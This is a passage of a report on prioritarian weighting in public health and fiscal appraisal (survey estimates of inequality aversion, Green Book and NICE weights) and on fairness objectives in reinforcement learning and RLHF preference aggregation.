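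With enough adjustments of this kind, a ranking can probably reproduce most deontic views. As with Maurice, however, we then have to decide which act is permissible before we can rank the outcomes, so the ranking does not explain why the act is permissible. It is simpler to keep an impartial score without h and apply it only to options that treat equal claims equally. Under that rule, you should toss the coin whatever the other hospitals do. The rule still needs an exception for Broome's choice between five people and one, where the only fair procedure has an even chance of letting the five die.

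## How strong the priority should be, and its use in public decisions

Applying a prioritarian score requires choosing a weighting function, which in the Atkinson family means choosing γ. Nagel's case suggests a value of nearly 1.9 for anyone who would move to the city, but one hypothetical case is weak evidence for a number that a health ministry might apply to millions of people. Economists have looked for better evidence by questioning the public and by studying existing government policies.

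### Leaky transfers

Suppose money is carried from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, so that some is lost on the way, for instance to administrative costs. How much may be lost before the transfer stops being worth making?

Suppose the richer person has twice the income of the poorer one, and a respondent will accept a loss of up to half the money. For this respondent, a small gain to the poorer person counts twice as much as the same gain to the richer one. An Atkinson function of income gives it 2^γ times the weight, so γ is 1. A respondent who accepts a loss of up to three-quarters has a γ of 2. In general, if the incomes are H and L and s is the smallest share that must arrive,

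γ = ln(1/s) / ln(H/L).

According to *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?*, leaky-bucket experiments find inequality aversion close to zero, meaning that respondents object to losing almost any money in a transfer from rich to poor. Studies that ask people to choose between income distributions find much more aversion to inequality. In some of them, the respondent picks a society for an imaginary grandchild without knowing whether the grandchild will be rich or poor. Because this choice is made behind a veil of ignorance, someone who is only being cautious on the grandchild's behalf will appear averse to inequality.

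### From an answer to a number

Health economists ask about years of healthy life instead of money. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) analysed 244 usable responses to an online survey. Before either programme, people in the poorest fifth of the population could expect 62 years in full health, and people in the richest fifth 74. Respondents chose seven times between two government programmes. Programme A always added 7 years for the richest fifth and 3 for the poorest. Programme B always added 3 years for the richest fifth, but its gain for the poorest fell with each choice, from 8 years to 2.

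The median respondent preferred B when it gave the poorest 4 years, but switched to A when B gave them only 3. We can calculate a value of γ from this as follows.

1. Take the midpoint, 3.5 years, as the point where the two programmes are equally good. With the poorest fifth listed first, A then leads to (65, 81) and B to (65.5, 77).
2. B gives the poorest half a year more than A and the richest four years less. If the programmes are equally good, each year for the poorest counts about 8 times as much as a year for the richest.
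3. On average across the two programmes, the poorest are at 65.25 and the richest at 79, a ratio of about 1.21. So 1.21^γ must be about 8, and γ is about ln 8 / ln 1.21 = 10.9.
4. For the exact value, solve 65^(1−γ) + 81^(1−γ) = 65.5^(1−γ) + 77^(1−γ). The solution is 10.95.

At the starting levels of 62 and 74, this γ gives a small gain for the poorest fifth 6.95 times the weight of the same gain for the richest fifth. A Kolm–Pollak function fitted to the same answer has a β of 0.15 and gives the poorest fifth's gain 6.20 times the weight.

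A γ of 10.95 is far higher than anything Nagel's case requires. The two groups' levels are proportionally close, so only a very steep function can give one group seven times the weight of the other. Over a larger gap, the weights become extreme. Someone with 37 healthy years would get nearly 2,000 times the weight of someone with 74 under the Atkinson function, and about 260 times under the Kolm–Pollak function. The respondents never considered a gap that large. We can infer from their answers roughly what weight they would give to the poorest fifth in England, but very little about the shape of g elsewhere.

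### Three countries

In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026) asked Americans almost the same questions in March 2023 and compared the answers with results from England and from their own earlier survey in Japan.

| | England | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable responses | 244 | 473 | 440 |
| Favour gains to the richest | 15.6% | 21.1% | 32.7% |
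| Give the poorest extra but limited weight | 51.0% | 35.7% | 20.7% |
| Choose equality even when the poorest gain nothing by it | 27.0% | 39.5% | 40.9% |

(The remaining respondents either maximised total health or cared only about the poorest.)

The median γ in the United States was 9.1. The median respondent switched at the same point in both countries, and the American figure was lower than the English one only because the American questionnaire started from 58 and 72 healthy years instead of 62 and 74. Shimamoto and colleagues had to guess the American levels because no direct estimates by income existed when they designed the survey.

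The respondents in the last row of the table chose programme B even when it gave the poorest no more than A did and gave the richest four years less. No rule that respects the Pareto principle can account for this choice, and no value of γ fits their answers. A quarter of the English sample and two-fifths of the American one chose levelling down in at least one question, although philosophers usually present it as something hardly anyone could approve of.

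Some respondents may have been in a hurry, since repeating one answer is the fastest way through the questions. In the American sample, 132 people chose A all seven times and 154 chose B all seven times, together making up 65% of the sample. Only 35 people gave the median answer. When Shimamoto and colleagues looked only at people who spent at least ten minutes on the questionnaire beyond its three-minute video, the median γ fell to about 6.2. Among those who spent at least fifteen, it fell to about 4.5. These figures exclude more than half of the original 965 participants because their answers fitted no consistent pattern.

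### Why estimates differ

*How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* compares 15 British studies. Eight found aversion to health inequality, two found none and five had mixed results. Some give a single figure for the weight on a gain to the less healthy group. These figures range from 1, which means no priority, to 166, which comes from a 2011 study by Paul Dolan and Aki Tsuchiya with a γ of 28.9. Another study gives only a lower limit of 6.8.

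Robson and colleagues suggest several reasons why their estimate is so much lower, although the basic questionnaire was the same. They showed respondents a video that encouraged them to think slowly. They also worked online, whereas Dolan and Tsuchiya interviewed people face to face, and respondents may want to appear generous to an interviewer. The earlier study also let people express their answers in half-years, which leaves room for more extreme values. In two Spanish studies with similar questions, the median respondent chose the more equal programme every time, so there was no γ to report.

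How researchers describe the groups also matters. Seven of the British studies asked about richer and poorer people, and the others used neutral labels. One of the neutral studies, by Richard Edlin and colleagues, gives a γ between 5.8 and 7.6, well below the English result for rich and poor. People who hear that the less healthy group is also poor may be trying to make up for the poverty as well as the ill health.

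### Does the number change the decision?

We can find out by comparing the same policies under different values of γ. Adler and Norheim's *Prioritarianism in Practice* does this for subjects such as taxation, health and climate policy. Robson and colleagues give an example from England's bowel cancer screening programme. A fixed budget can pay either for reminders to everyone or for reminders aimed at people in the most deprived areas. The table shows the gains per 100,000 people in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year in full health. The second row uses the equally distributed equivalent.

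| | Universal reminder | Targeted reminder |
|---|---|---|
| No priority (γ = 0) | 4,000 | 3,850 |
| γ = 10.95 | 3,260 | 3,310 |

The targeted reminder ranks above the universal one only if γ is greater than about 8. The median English answer is above that threshold, but the neutral study's range of 5.8 to 7.6, the slowest American respondents' 4.5 and any value near 2 are below it. The universal reminder produces only about 4% more health, but reversing the ranking takes a very steep function because the proportional difference in lifetime health between the groups is so small. Whether the health service should target its reminders thus depends on whether poverty is itself a reason to give a person's health more weight.

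### Income, health and well-being

None of these studies measures exactly what a prioritarian needs, which is the weight on gains in lifetime well-being. The income studies are furthest from it. For a prioritarian, the value of giving someone an extra pound is

(well-being the pound adds) × (priority weight at that person's level).

A utilitarian ignores the second factor but can still accept a leaky transfer, since a pound usually adds more well-being to a poorer life. A γ of 1 for income could therefore reflect no priority at all. Healthy years are a closer measure of well-being than income, but people with equally long and healthy lives may be very unequally well off in other ways. A better survey would describe whole lives and ask about gains in well-being, but its designers would first have to determine how large each gain is. Broome and Otsuka raised this problem for prioritarians in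 general.

Estimates from tax schedules also concern income. One common method assumes that a government sets income tax so that everyone sacrifices the same amount of well-being. Suppose an extra pound is worth c^(−η) to someone with an income of c. The number η is the *elasticity of marginal utility*, and a higher η means that the value of money falls faster as income rises. For people on slightly different incomes to make the same sacrifice, an extra pound valued at income before tax must be worth as much as the part of it that remains, valued at income after tax. This gives

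η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate).

A tax schedule that takes 20% of someone's income, and 25% of their last pound, implies an η of about 1.3. But a real tax schedule also reflects lobbying, the need for revenue and worries about discouraging work. A more elaborate method takes account of how people respond to taxes, and finds the weights that would make the existing schedule the best one available. We can then say that the government acts as if it held those weights, but not whether they are the right ones.

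### Weights in the Green Book

The British government's manual for appraising spending proposals, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), lets analysts weight costs and benefits by income. The weight for a group is

(national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3,

after an adjustment for the size and make-up of households. Suppose the national median is £30,000 and two options cost the same:

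| | Group's median income | Benefit | Weight | Weighted benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | £20,000 | £6 million | 1.69 | £10.2 million |
| Option B | £45,000 | £10 million | 0.59 | £5.9 million |

Applying the weights makes A better than B, reversing the unweighted result. Analysts who use weights must present both the weighted and unweighted results, so a minister can see how much depends on the weighting.

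The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of η from international evidence, and the Treasury justifies it by saying that £1,000 is worth more to a low-income household. This is the utilitarian argument from the diminishing usefulness of money, which gives no extra priority to the worse off as such. The exponent gives a household on £15,000 about 6.1 times the weight of one on £60,000. A prioritarian would then apply a second weight for lower well-being. If the two households' levels of well-being were 50 and 80, a γ of 1 would multiply the ratio by 1.6, to about 9.7.

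The Treasury uses a different η when it compares people alive now with later, richer generations. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes 1.0, though it cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people will be about 2.7 times as rich in fifty years, and raising η from 1.0 to 1.3 would cut the weight on their gains by a further quarter. So concern for poorer people can count against spending on the future. In estimates of the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, a higher γ can lower the figure by giving less weight to richer generations, or raise it by giving more weight to harm in poor countries.

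### Severity weights at NICE

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. Under its manual, NICE counts every QALY equally by default. It normally considers a treatment good value if it costs less than £25,000 per QALY, and requires a stronger case as the cost rises to £35,000 and beyond. But for severe conditions, its committee can multiply the QALYs gained. Severity depends on *absolute shortfall*, the number of future QALYs that patients lose to the condition under current care, and *proportional shortfall*, that loss as a share of the QALYs they could otherwise expect.

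| Weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | 0.95 or more | 18 or more |

If the absolute and proportional shortfalls give different weights, the higher weight applies. *Technical Support Document 23* (Wailoo, 2024) works through an example of patients with an average age of 62, a third of them women. With later years discounted at 3.5%, similar people in the general population can expect 11.96 QALYs and the patients can expect 6.03. The absolute shortfall is 11.96 − 6.03 = 5.93 QALYs and the proportional shortfall is 5.93 ÷ 11.96 = 0.50, so the weight is 1.

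To see what the weights can do, suppose a new treatment costs an extra £20,000 per patient and adds half a QALY. Here it is for Wailoo's patients and for two sicker groups of the same age and sex:

| QALYs under current care | Proportional shortfall | Weight | Weighted gain | Cost per weighted QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.03 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | £40,000 |
| 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 0.60 | £33,333 |
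| 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.7 | 0.85 | £23,529 |

The cost per weighted QALY falls below £25,000 only for the sickest group. At £25,000 per QALY, the £20,000 could have produced 0.8 QALYs for other patients, so funding the treatment lowers total health by 0.3 QALYs for each person treated. NICE openly accepts such losses. Its committees see the net effect on health with and without the weighting, and may recommend a treatment that reduces total health if the patients are ill enough.

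The rule gives priority to the worse off in a limited sense. As Wailoo points out, it ignores past health. A 62-year-old who has been ill since childhood gets the same weight as one who fell ill last week if their prospects are the same, and a whole-life prioritarian would object to this. Age also matters because, in this example, 62-year-olds have fewer than 12 discounted QALYs to lose and so cannot qualify through absolute shortfall.

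NICE also multiplies the whole gain by a factor that depends on where the patient starts, which is the kind of weighting Weber argues against. Suppose a treatment takes the sickest group from 0.5 QALYs to 6.5. All 6 QALYs get a weight of 1.7, for a total of 10.2. Suppose instead that the same progress comes in two stages. The first treatment takes patients to 1.5 QALYs and becomes part of current care. Patients then have a proportional shortfall of 0.87, so the 5 QALYs from the second treatment get a weight of only 1.2, and the two stages together score 1.7 + 6 = 7.7. A prioritarian sum would give the same total either way.

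NICE's severity weights are small compared with those from surveys. The median English respondent gives the poorest fifth nearly seven times the weight of the richest fifth, who have 12 more healthy years, whereas NICE's highest weight for severity is 1.7. NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) explains that the scheme had to displace no more health elsewhere than the rule it replaced in 2022, which favoured end-of-life treatments. This limited the weights regardless of public opinion. NICE and the health department have since commissioned a larger survey of public preferences, which NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026) says could inform the weights.

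### A short-lived rule in the United States

Circular A-4 sets out how American federal agencies should assess the costs and benefits of regulations. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued a new version on 9 November 2023. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes how this version allowed agencies to use distributional weights based on the marginal utility of income, the same justification as the Green Book's. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the new version was to cover proposed rules from March 2024 and the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025.

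The budget office rescinded it that same January (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). In April 2025 the office's director, Vought, also revoked the 2023 version of the companion circular on federal spending programmes and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Cordes, who had reviewed the draft of the new Circular A-4 and thought a revision was warranted, still described that circular as rescinded in February 2026.

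### Should taxes do the redistributing?

Many economists think officials should appraise projects without distributional weights and leave redistribution to taxes and cash benefits. In the Green Book example, the government could choose option B, which is worth £10 million to the richer group, then tax that group £8 million and give the money to the poorer group. If a quarter of the money is lost in the transfer, the poorer group receives £6 million, as much as under option A, and the richer group is still £2 million better off.

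The argument works here as long as less than 40% of the money is lost. Its defenders add that projects cause losses too, because if a government reliably builds things for people on low incomes, earning more becomes slightly less worthwhile, as it does under an income tax.

The usual reply is that compensation helps the poorer group only if the richer group actually pays it. An official comparing a clinic with a road cannot raise taxes. If nobody else will, the choice is between £6 million for the poorer group and £10 million for the richer one.

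This reply justifies some weighting, but not every possible weight. In the example, the Green Book gives a pound for the poorer group about 2.9 times the weight of a pound for the richer one. A government that believed this figure should also be willing to redistribute through taxes from the richer group to the poorer until about 65% of the next pound was lost in the transfer. If it is unwilling, it is using different standards for projects and taxes, and it should explain why to both groups.

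The objection is weakest in health care. Taxes depend mainly on income, so they often miss people who are badly off for other reasons, and no tax can move healthy years from one person to another. A patient who expects half a QALY under current care may have little use for a cash payment. Any priority for that patient will have to come from decisions about which treatments to fund.

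## Fairness terms in reinforcement learning

A ministry that compares two health programmes can apply its priority weights once, to the expected results. Software that dispatches taxis or grants loans makes thousands of small decisions, and engineers can train it by *reinforcement learning*. At each step, the system observes the *state* of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called a *reward*. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over time:

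r₁ + δr₂ + δ²r₃ + …

The discount factor δ is at most 1 and gives later rewards less weight. Most papers call it γ, but this report already uses γ for the strength of priority. The worked examples below set δ to 1.

If the decisions affect several people, designers can define a separate reward for each person. The return is then a list of totals, one per person, and the designers need an objective that turns the list into a single number. An early example is the AI Economist, which researchers at Salesforce presented in 2020. In a simulated economy, artificial workers learn to earn money while a planner learns to set tax rates. The planner's objective is equality × productivity. Productivity is the total money earned, and equality is 1 minus the Gini index, rescaled so that it is 0 when one worker has everything.

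If two workers earn 30 and 10, equality is 0.5 and total income is 40, so the score is 0.5 × 40 = 20, twice the lower income. For three workers, the score is 2v₁ + v₂, where v₁ is the lowest income and v₂ the middle one. The objective is therefore a rank-weighted sum that gives the highest income zero weight, so raising that income alone doesn't change the score.

### Adding across people but not over time

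Suppose a system can give 10 units of well-being to either Ann or Ben at each of two steps. With the square root as the weighting function, we can add up each person's units and then take the root, or we can take the root at each step:

| | Totals | Roots of the totals | Roots at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann first, then Ben | (10, 10) | 6.32 | 6.32 |
| Ann both times | (20, 0) | 4.47 | 6.32 |

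Only the roots of the totals give taking turns a higher score. The logarithm of a total also differs from the sum of the logarithms of its parts, since ln(10 + 10) is about 3.0 while ln 10 + ln 10 is about 4.6. So a score can be additive across people without being additive over time.

The last column is a form of temporal prioritarianism, which does not distinguish taking turns from fixed ranks. A whole-life prioritarian takes the root of each person's total, so the value of giving Ann another unit depends on how much she has already had. An ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot reflect how much she has already had.

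### What a single reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, worked out when one reward function can replace several. Let J_A and J_B be Ann's and Ben's expected returns under a policy, and take any objective that ranks all policies by these two numbers. A single reward can reproduce the ranking exactly when it is the ranking by

w_A·J_A + w_B·J_B, for some fixed weights w_A and w_B.

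The proof has four steps.

1. For each policy, list how often it can be expected to take each action in each state, with later occurrences discounted. The expected return from any reward function is a sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.
2. Suppose a single reward R reproduces the ranking. If two policies have the same J_A and the same J_B, the objective ranks them equally, so they must also have the same expected return from R.
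3. Choose an attainable list of frequencies that is not at the edge of the attainable set. We can shrink any two points in the surrounding space towards it until both are attainable. Shrinking preserves equalities between linear functions, so step 2 holds throughout that space.
4. A linear function that changes only when J_A or J_B changes must be a weighted sum of the two.

Skalse and Abate compare this result to Harsanyi's theorem. Step 2 takes the place of ex ante Pareto. Harsanyi assumed a ranking of every possible lottery, but this theorem requires a ranking only of the lotteries that some policy can produce.

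Maximin is an example of an objective that the theorem excludes. Suppose the system gives a single unit to Ann with probability p and otherwise to Ben, so that their expected returns are p and 1 − p. Maximin ranks p = ½ above both p = 0 and p = 1. A weighted sum ranks all three equally if the weights are equal, and ranks one of the extremes first if they are not. A single reward can represent maximin only in an environment where the same person is worst off under every policy, because that person's reward can then serve as the single reward.

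These results concern the ranking of all policies. If we only want one policy to rank first, and it always takes the same action in the same state, some reward will achieve this. But we would have to know the best policy before writing the reward. Training in a complex environment also rarely finds the best policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the others.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, if δ is at least 0.5, no reward function has a return that always equals the logarithm of another reward function's return, unless that other reward function is trivial. This result too has an exception. A suitable reward can exist in a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state, so the state already shows what has happened so far.

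### Adding memory to the state

We can create the same situation elsewhere by including each person's running total in the state. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, then set the reward at each step to the *rise* in the score. If F is the score and T₀, T₁, T₂ are the successive lists of totals, the rewards add up to

[F(T₁) − F(T₀)] + [F(T₂) − F(T₁)] = F(T₂) − F(T₀).

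In the square-root example, giving Ann her first 10 units yields a reward of 3.16. Giving her a second 10 would yield only 1.31 more, while giving Ben his first 10 would yield 3.16. A single reward can therefore represent a whole-life prioritarian sum, as long as the state includes each person's total so far.

The designer still has to decide *when* to assess fairness. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, compare two ways of delivering 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. The table shows the running totals in thousands of doses:

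| End of month | Country A first, then B | Both every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (20, 0) | (10, 10) |
| 2 | (40, 0) | (20, 20) |
| 3 | (40, 20) | (30, 30) |
| 4 | (40, 40) | (40, 40) |

*Long-term* fairness depends only on the last row, where the plans are equal. *Periodic* fairness depends on the totals at regular intervals. If we add up the lower figure for each month, the first plan scores 60 and the second 100. *Anytime* fairness depends on the totals at every step, and *bounded* fairness depends on the totals at points the designer chooses in some other way, such as after every million doses. Since people in country B may die while they wait, there is a strong case for looking at more than the last row.

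If country B goes first in the next round of deliveries, the two delays arguably cancel out. A score that rates each month and then adds the ratings cannot easily reflect this, because a monthly rating does not record which country was behind. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also consider adding up each country's lead or shortfall over time before applying a penalty.

A finite memory is provably enough exactly when each person's status can take only finitely many values and a machine with finitely many internal states could compute the current values in one pass through the history. A running total with no upper limit doesn't meet this condition, but that isn't a problem if the system stops after a fixed number of steps. To save memory, a designer can store only how far each person is ahead of the worst off. This loses nothing under maximin, a rank-weighted sum or a Kolm–Pollak function,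 because giving everyone the same extra amount never changes how these functions rank outcomes. Under the logarithm, it can lead to the wrong choice.

This kind of memory records what people have received, not what they had a chance of receiving. It therefore avoids the harsh result of Epstein and Segal's rule, under which the loser of a coin toss gets no compensation because they could have won.

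### Two orders of averaging

Papers on reinforcement learning often call the score of a list of returns its *welfare*. When results are uncertain, the ex ante approach takes the welfare of the expected returns, and the ex post approach takes the expected welfare of the returns. Suppose one policy flips a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another always gives each person 0.4:

| | Lowest expected return | Expected lowest return |
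|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 each | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a case of this kind with the Nash product, and the numbers are the same if we take the square root of the product. They choose expected welfare over the welfare of expected rewards because the second measure can count a policy as fair even if every run is unfair.

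*Inference-Time Policy Alignment* takes the opposite view, that only the welfare of expected returns guarantees fair treatment. But the rewards that Siddique and colleagues use add up, in each run, to the welfare of that run's totals, so maximising the expected sum of rewards maximises expected welfare instead. The coin flip scores 0.5 under their stated goal and 0 under their rewards.

No amount of memory would close this gap, because under any single reward the flip is worth the average of its two results, as with the coin toss for a kidney.

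Whether it is better to average before or after applying the weights depends partly on what a run represents. If a run is one day of a taxi service, and a coin toss each morning decides which of two districts gets the taxis, each district gets about half the service over a year. The expected return then approximates what people receive, so even an ex post prioritarian should average before applying the weights. If a run is the only time a hospital allocates a kidney to one of two patients, the expected return is an outcome that neither patient will have.

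Expected welfare is also harder to maximise than the welfare of expected returns, which counts half a chance of an item as half an item and so treats every item as divisible. Fan and colleagues imagine a system that receives indivisible items one at a time and decides who gets each. Maximising the Nash score of the result is a known problem, and no efficient method can come arbitrarily close to the best answer in every case (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P is not equal to NP).

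The Nash score can also depend on whether the system remembers past allocations. Suppose that chance gives a unit to one of ten users, and the system must then choose one user to leave out and give a unit to each of the other nine. If it has a record of who received the first unit, it can leave that person out, so everyone ends up with one unit and the Nash score is 1. Without the record, it has only a one in ten chance of leaving out the right person. If it leaves out anyone else, that person ends up with nothing and the Nash score is zero, so the expected score is 0.1.

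### FairDICE and its replication

Trial and error is unacceptable when an error could injure a patient. *Offline* reinforcement learning avoids this by learning from a fixed record of past decisions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, apply it to the welfare of expected returns. Their algorithm maximises

g(J₁) + g(J₂) + … + g(J_N) − β × (departure from the recorded behaviour),

where g is one of the Atkinson functions and β sets how closely the policy must follow the record.

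The algorithm learns a weight for each objective along with the policy. At the best policy, each weight equals the slope of g at that objective's expected return, which for the logarithm is 1 divided by the return. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one action yields (1, 4) and the other yields (3, 1). If we ignore the record, the best policy under the logarithm takes the first action about 58% of the time. The expected returns are then 1.83 and 2.75, and the weights are 0.545 and 0.364. With these weights fixed, both actions have a weighted sum of 2, so every policy has the same weighted sum. The penalty for departing from the record breaks the tie, and Kim and colleagues prove that the weighted sum then has the same unique best policy as the original objective.

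In one test, an agent moves around a grid of four rooms with three goals, each rewarding a different objective. The algorithm learned from 300 random walks. *Jain's index* is 1 when the returns are equal and ⅓ when one of the three objectives receives all of the return.

| Policy | Total return | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded random walks | 0.024 | 0.710 |
| Trained for the highest total | 0.086 | 0.500 |
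| FairDICE with the logarithm | 0.082 | 0.996 |

FairDICE made the returns almost equal at a cost of about 5% of the total.

Kim and colleagues also reported that, in tests on simulated robots, FairDICE did at least as well as other methods and worked for a wide range of values of β. In *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), Adema, Galliamov and colleagues traced these results to a coding error. The program multiplied the term for each recorded action by every action's weight, instead of only its own, and added up the products. This in effect gave all the actions the same weight, so FairDICE was imitating the recorded actions and β had no effect. Kim and colleagues confirmed the error.

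After correcting it, Adema and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on β, and that most values of β did worse than imitation. Even with a well-chosen β, FairDICE did only about as well as imitation on most of the robot datasets, and clearly better on one. They suspect that the recorded robots behaved much alike whichever objective their training had favoured, so copying the average behaviour already balanced the objectives. A high fairness score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the fairness term has any effect.

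The error did not affect the grid tests, and Adema and colleagues reproduced those results. When they then used a record in which 80% of visits were to one goal, Jain's index peaked at 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for a balanced record. They also built a model society of 100 individuals in five groups, where groups that have gained in the past tend to get better options later. FairDICE learned a fairly even policy from random past decisions but failed to do so from biased ones. This is a serious limitation because biased records are the ones people most want to correct.

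### Choosing the weights later

A designer may not know in advance how much priority to give the worse off. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one network on many different sets of rank weights, so a user can choose the weights afterwards. The weights are assigned by how well each objective is doing relative to the others, so they cannot favor a particular objective. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, whichever objective is doing worse gets the 0.9.

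One version of their method includes past rewards in the state. In their example, the totals so far are (10, 0) and the rank weights are 0.8 and 0.2:

| Next reward | Score of the next reward alone | Score of the new totals |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 2 | 10 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 7 |

Without the past totals, the system would choose the even reward and leave the second objective far behind.

Another version also chooses actions at random, which can raise the lowest *expected* return. In the example from FairDICE, always taking the same action leaves one objective with a return of 1, but taking the first action 40% of the time gives both objectives an expected return of 2.2. Anyone who cares about the result of each run will not count this as a gain.

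The benchmarks involved managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, collecting three kinds of resource, and advertising seven products. Siddique and colleagues report higher welfare scores with memory than without it, and the highest scores with both memory and random actions. In the resource test, the version with random actions collected more in total, but its results were less even. They also report *hypervolume*, which measures the quality and range of the available trade-offs but not their fairness. In the resource test, hypervolume was 16.9 without memory, 20.4 with memory, and 24.4 with both memory and random actions, compared with 17.5 for the method they built on. In the advertising test, the differences were too small to mean much.

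*Inference-Time Policy Alignment* deals with a system whose training is already finished. The original policy stays fixed, and a second, smaller network estimates how much each action would add to welfare, given the totals so far. The adjusted system then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

(original probability) × e^(λ × estimated welfare gain),

where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The table shows average results for a policy trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, to harvest four crops:

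| | Total | Lowest crop | Highest crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Adjusted afterwards | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Retrained for fairness | 483 | 52 | 203 |

The adjustment raised the total but did almost nothing for the lowest crop, probably because multiplying a near-zero probability usually leaves it near zero, so the method can't do much for an objective that the original policy ignores. Retraining is not always better. With a different algorithm, A2C, the lowest crop stayed at zero even after retraining. In the otter and abalone test, Siddique and colleagues found that the adjusted policies produced the most even populations.

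### What the benchmarks call fair

Hardly any of these tests involve benefits to people. The robots balance speed against energy use, and the harvesting system balances apples, melons, berries and wheat. Wheat has no claim to be harvested as often as melons, and nobody is badly off when a robot is slow, so the moral arguments for priority to the worse off don't apply. A concave score can still be useful in such cases because it stops a system from neglecting one of its goals.

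In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025), the recipients are at least separate agents with their own rewards. In one of the games, the leader moves first and gets 2, while the other player gets 1. Over ten rounds, a permanent leader would get 20 and the other player 10, whereas taking turns would give each of them 15. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi train a mediator to choose who leads, and include past rewards in its state. But the players are programs, and the designer specifies their rewards.

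The designer's choice of units can also determine who counts as worst off. In the resource test, a stone is worth 0.4 and a gem is worth 1, so a system that collects two of each will treat stones as the neglected resource. The Nash product avoids this because multiplying all of one objective's rewards by the same number never changes the ranking. Fan and colleagues confirmed this in a similar game by greatly increasing the reward for swords. A system trained on a weighted sum began to ignore gems, while one trained on the Nash score kept roughly the same balance. The Nash product still needs a meaningful zero, and the robot tests reset the zero by rescaling every reward to run from 0 to 1.

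Even when a test models people, it may measure benefit poorly. Alamdari and colleagues simulate a bank that lends to two groups and must make a profit of at least 10%. Their fairness score is the difference between the numbers of loans that the two groups receive. In the simulation, a borrower's credit score falls if they fail to repay, but the fairness score counts that loan as a benefit like any other.

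## Combining many people's preferences when training language models

In most of those tests, the designers wrote the rewards themselves. But nobody can write a formula that identifies good answers to every question a user might ask a chatbot, so developers infer the reward from people's judgements. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Because people disagree about which answers are good, the method has to combine their preferences.

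### How comparisons become a reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, and human raters pick the better answer in each pair.
3. A *reward model* gives each answer a number r. The developers assume that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), and fit the numbers that make the raters' actual choices most likely.
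4. The developers train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model in step 1.

Step 3 normally pools everyone's choices. If 80% of raters pick A over B, the fitted difference r(A) − r(B) is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, whether the other 20% mind a little or a great deal. Pooling is thus a rule for combining people's preferences, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the pooled probabilities are an average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. They also prove that a group's own reward must differ from the pooled reward by at least a certain amount, which is larger for small groups with unusual preferences.

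Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identify the rule. Given enough data on randomly chosen pairs, the pooled reward ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| | Prefer it to A | Prefer it to B | Prefer it to C | Average |
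|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would come first, so the ranking of A and B depends on an answer the model may never give. The majority could also put A first by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

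### Average utility as the target

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, argue that the reward should follow the population's average utility, citing Harsanyi's theorem. Pooled training can miss this target badly. In one of their examples, 70% of users slightly prefer an answer to the alternative, by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% strongly prefer the alternative, say by 10. The answer is worse on average, since 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. But by the formula in step 3, the first group picks it 73% of the time and the second almost never, so it wins about 51% of all comparisons and gets the higher reward, as it would even if the minority's loss were 1,000.

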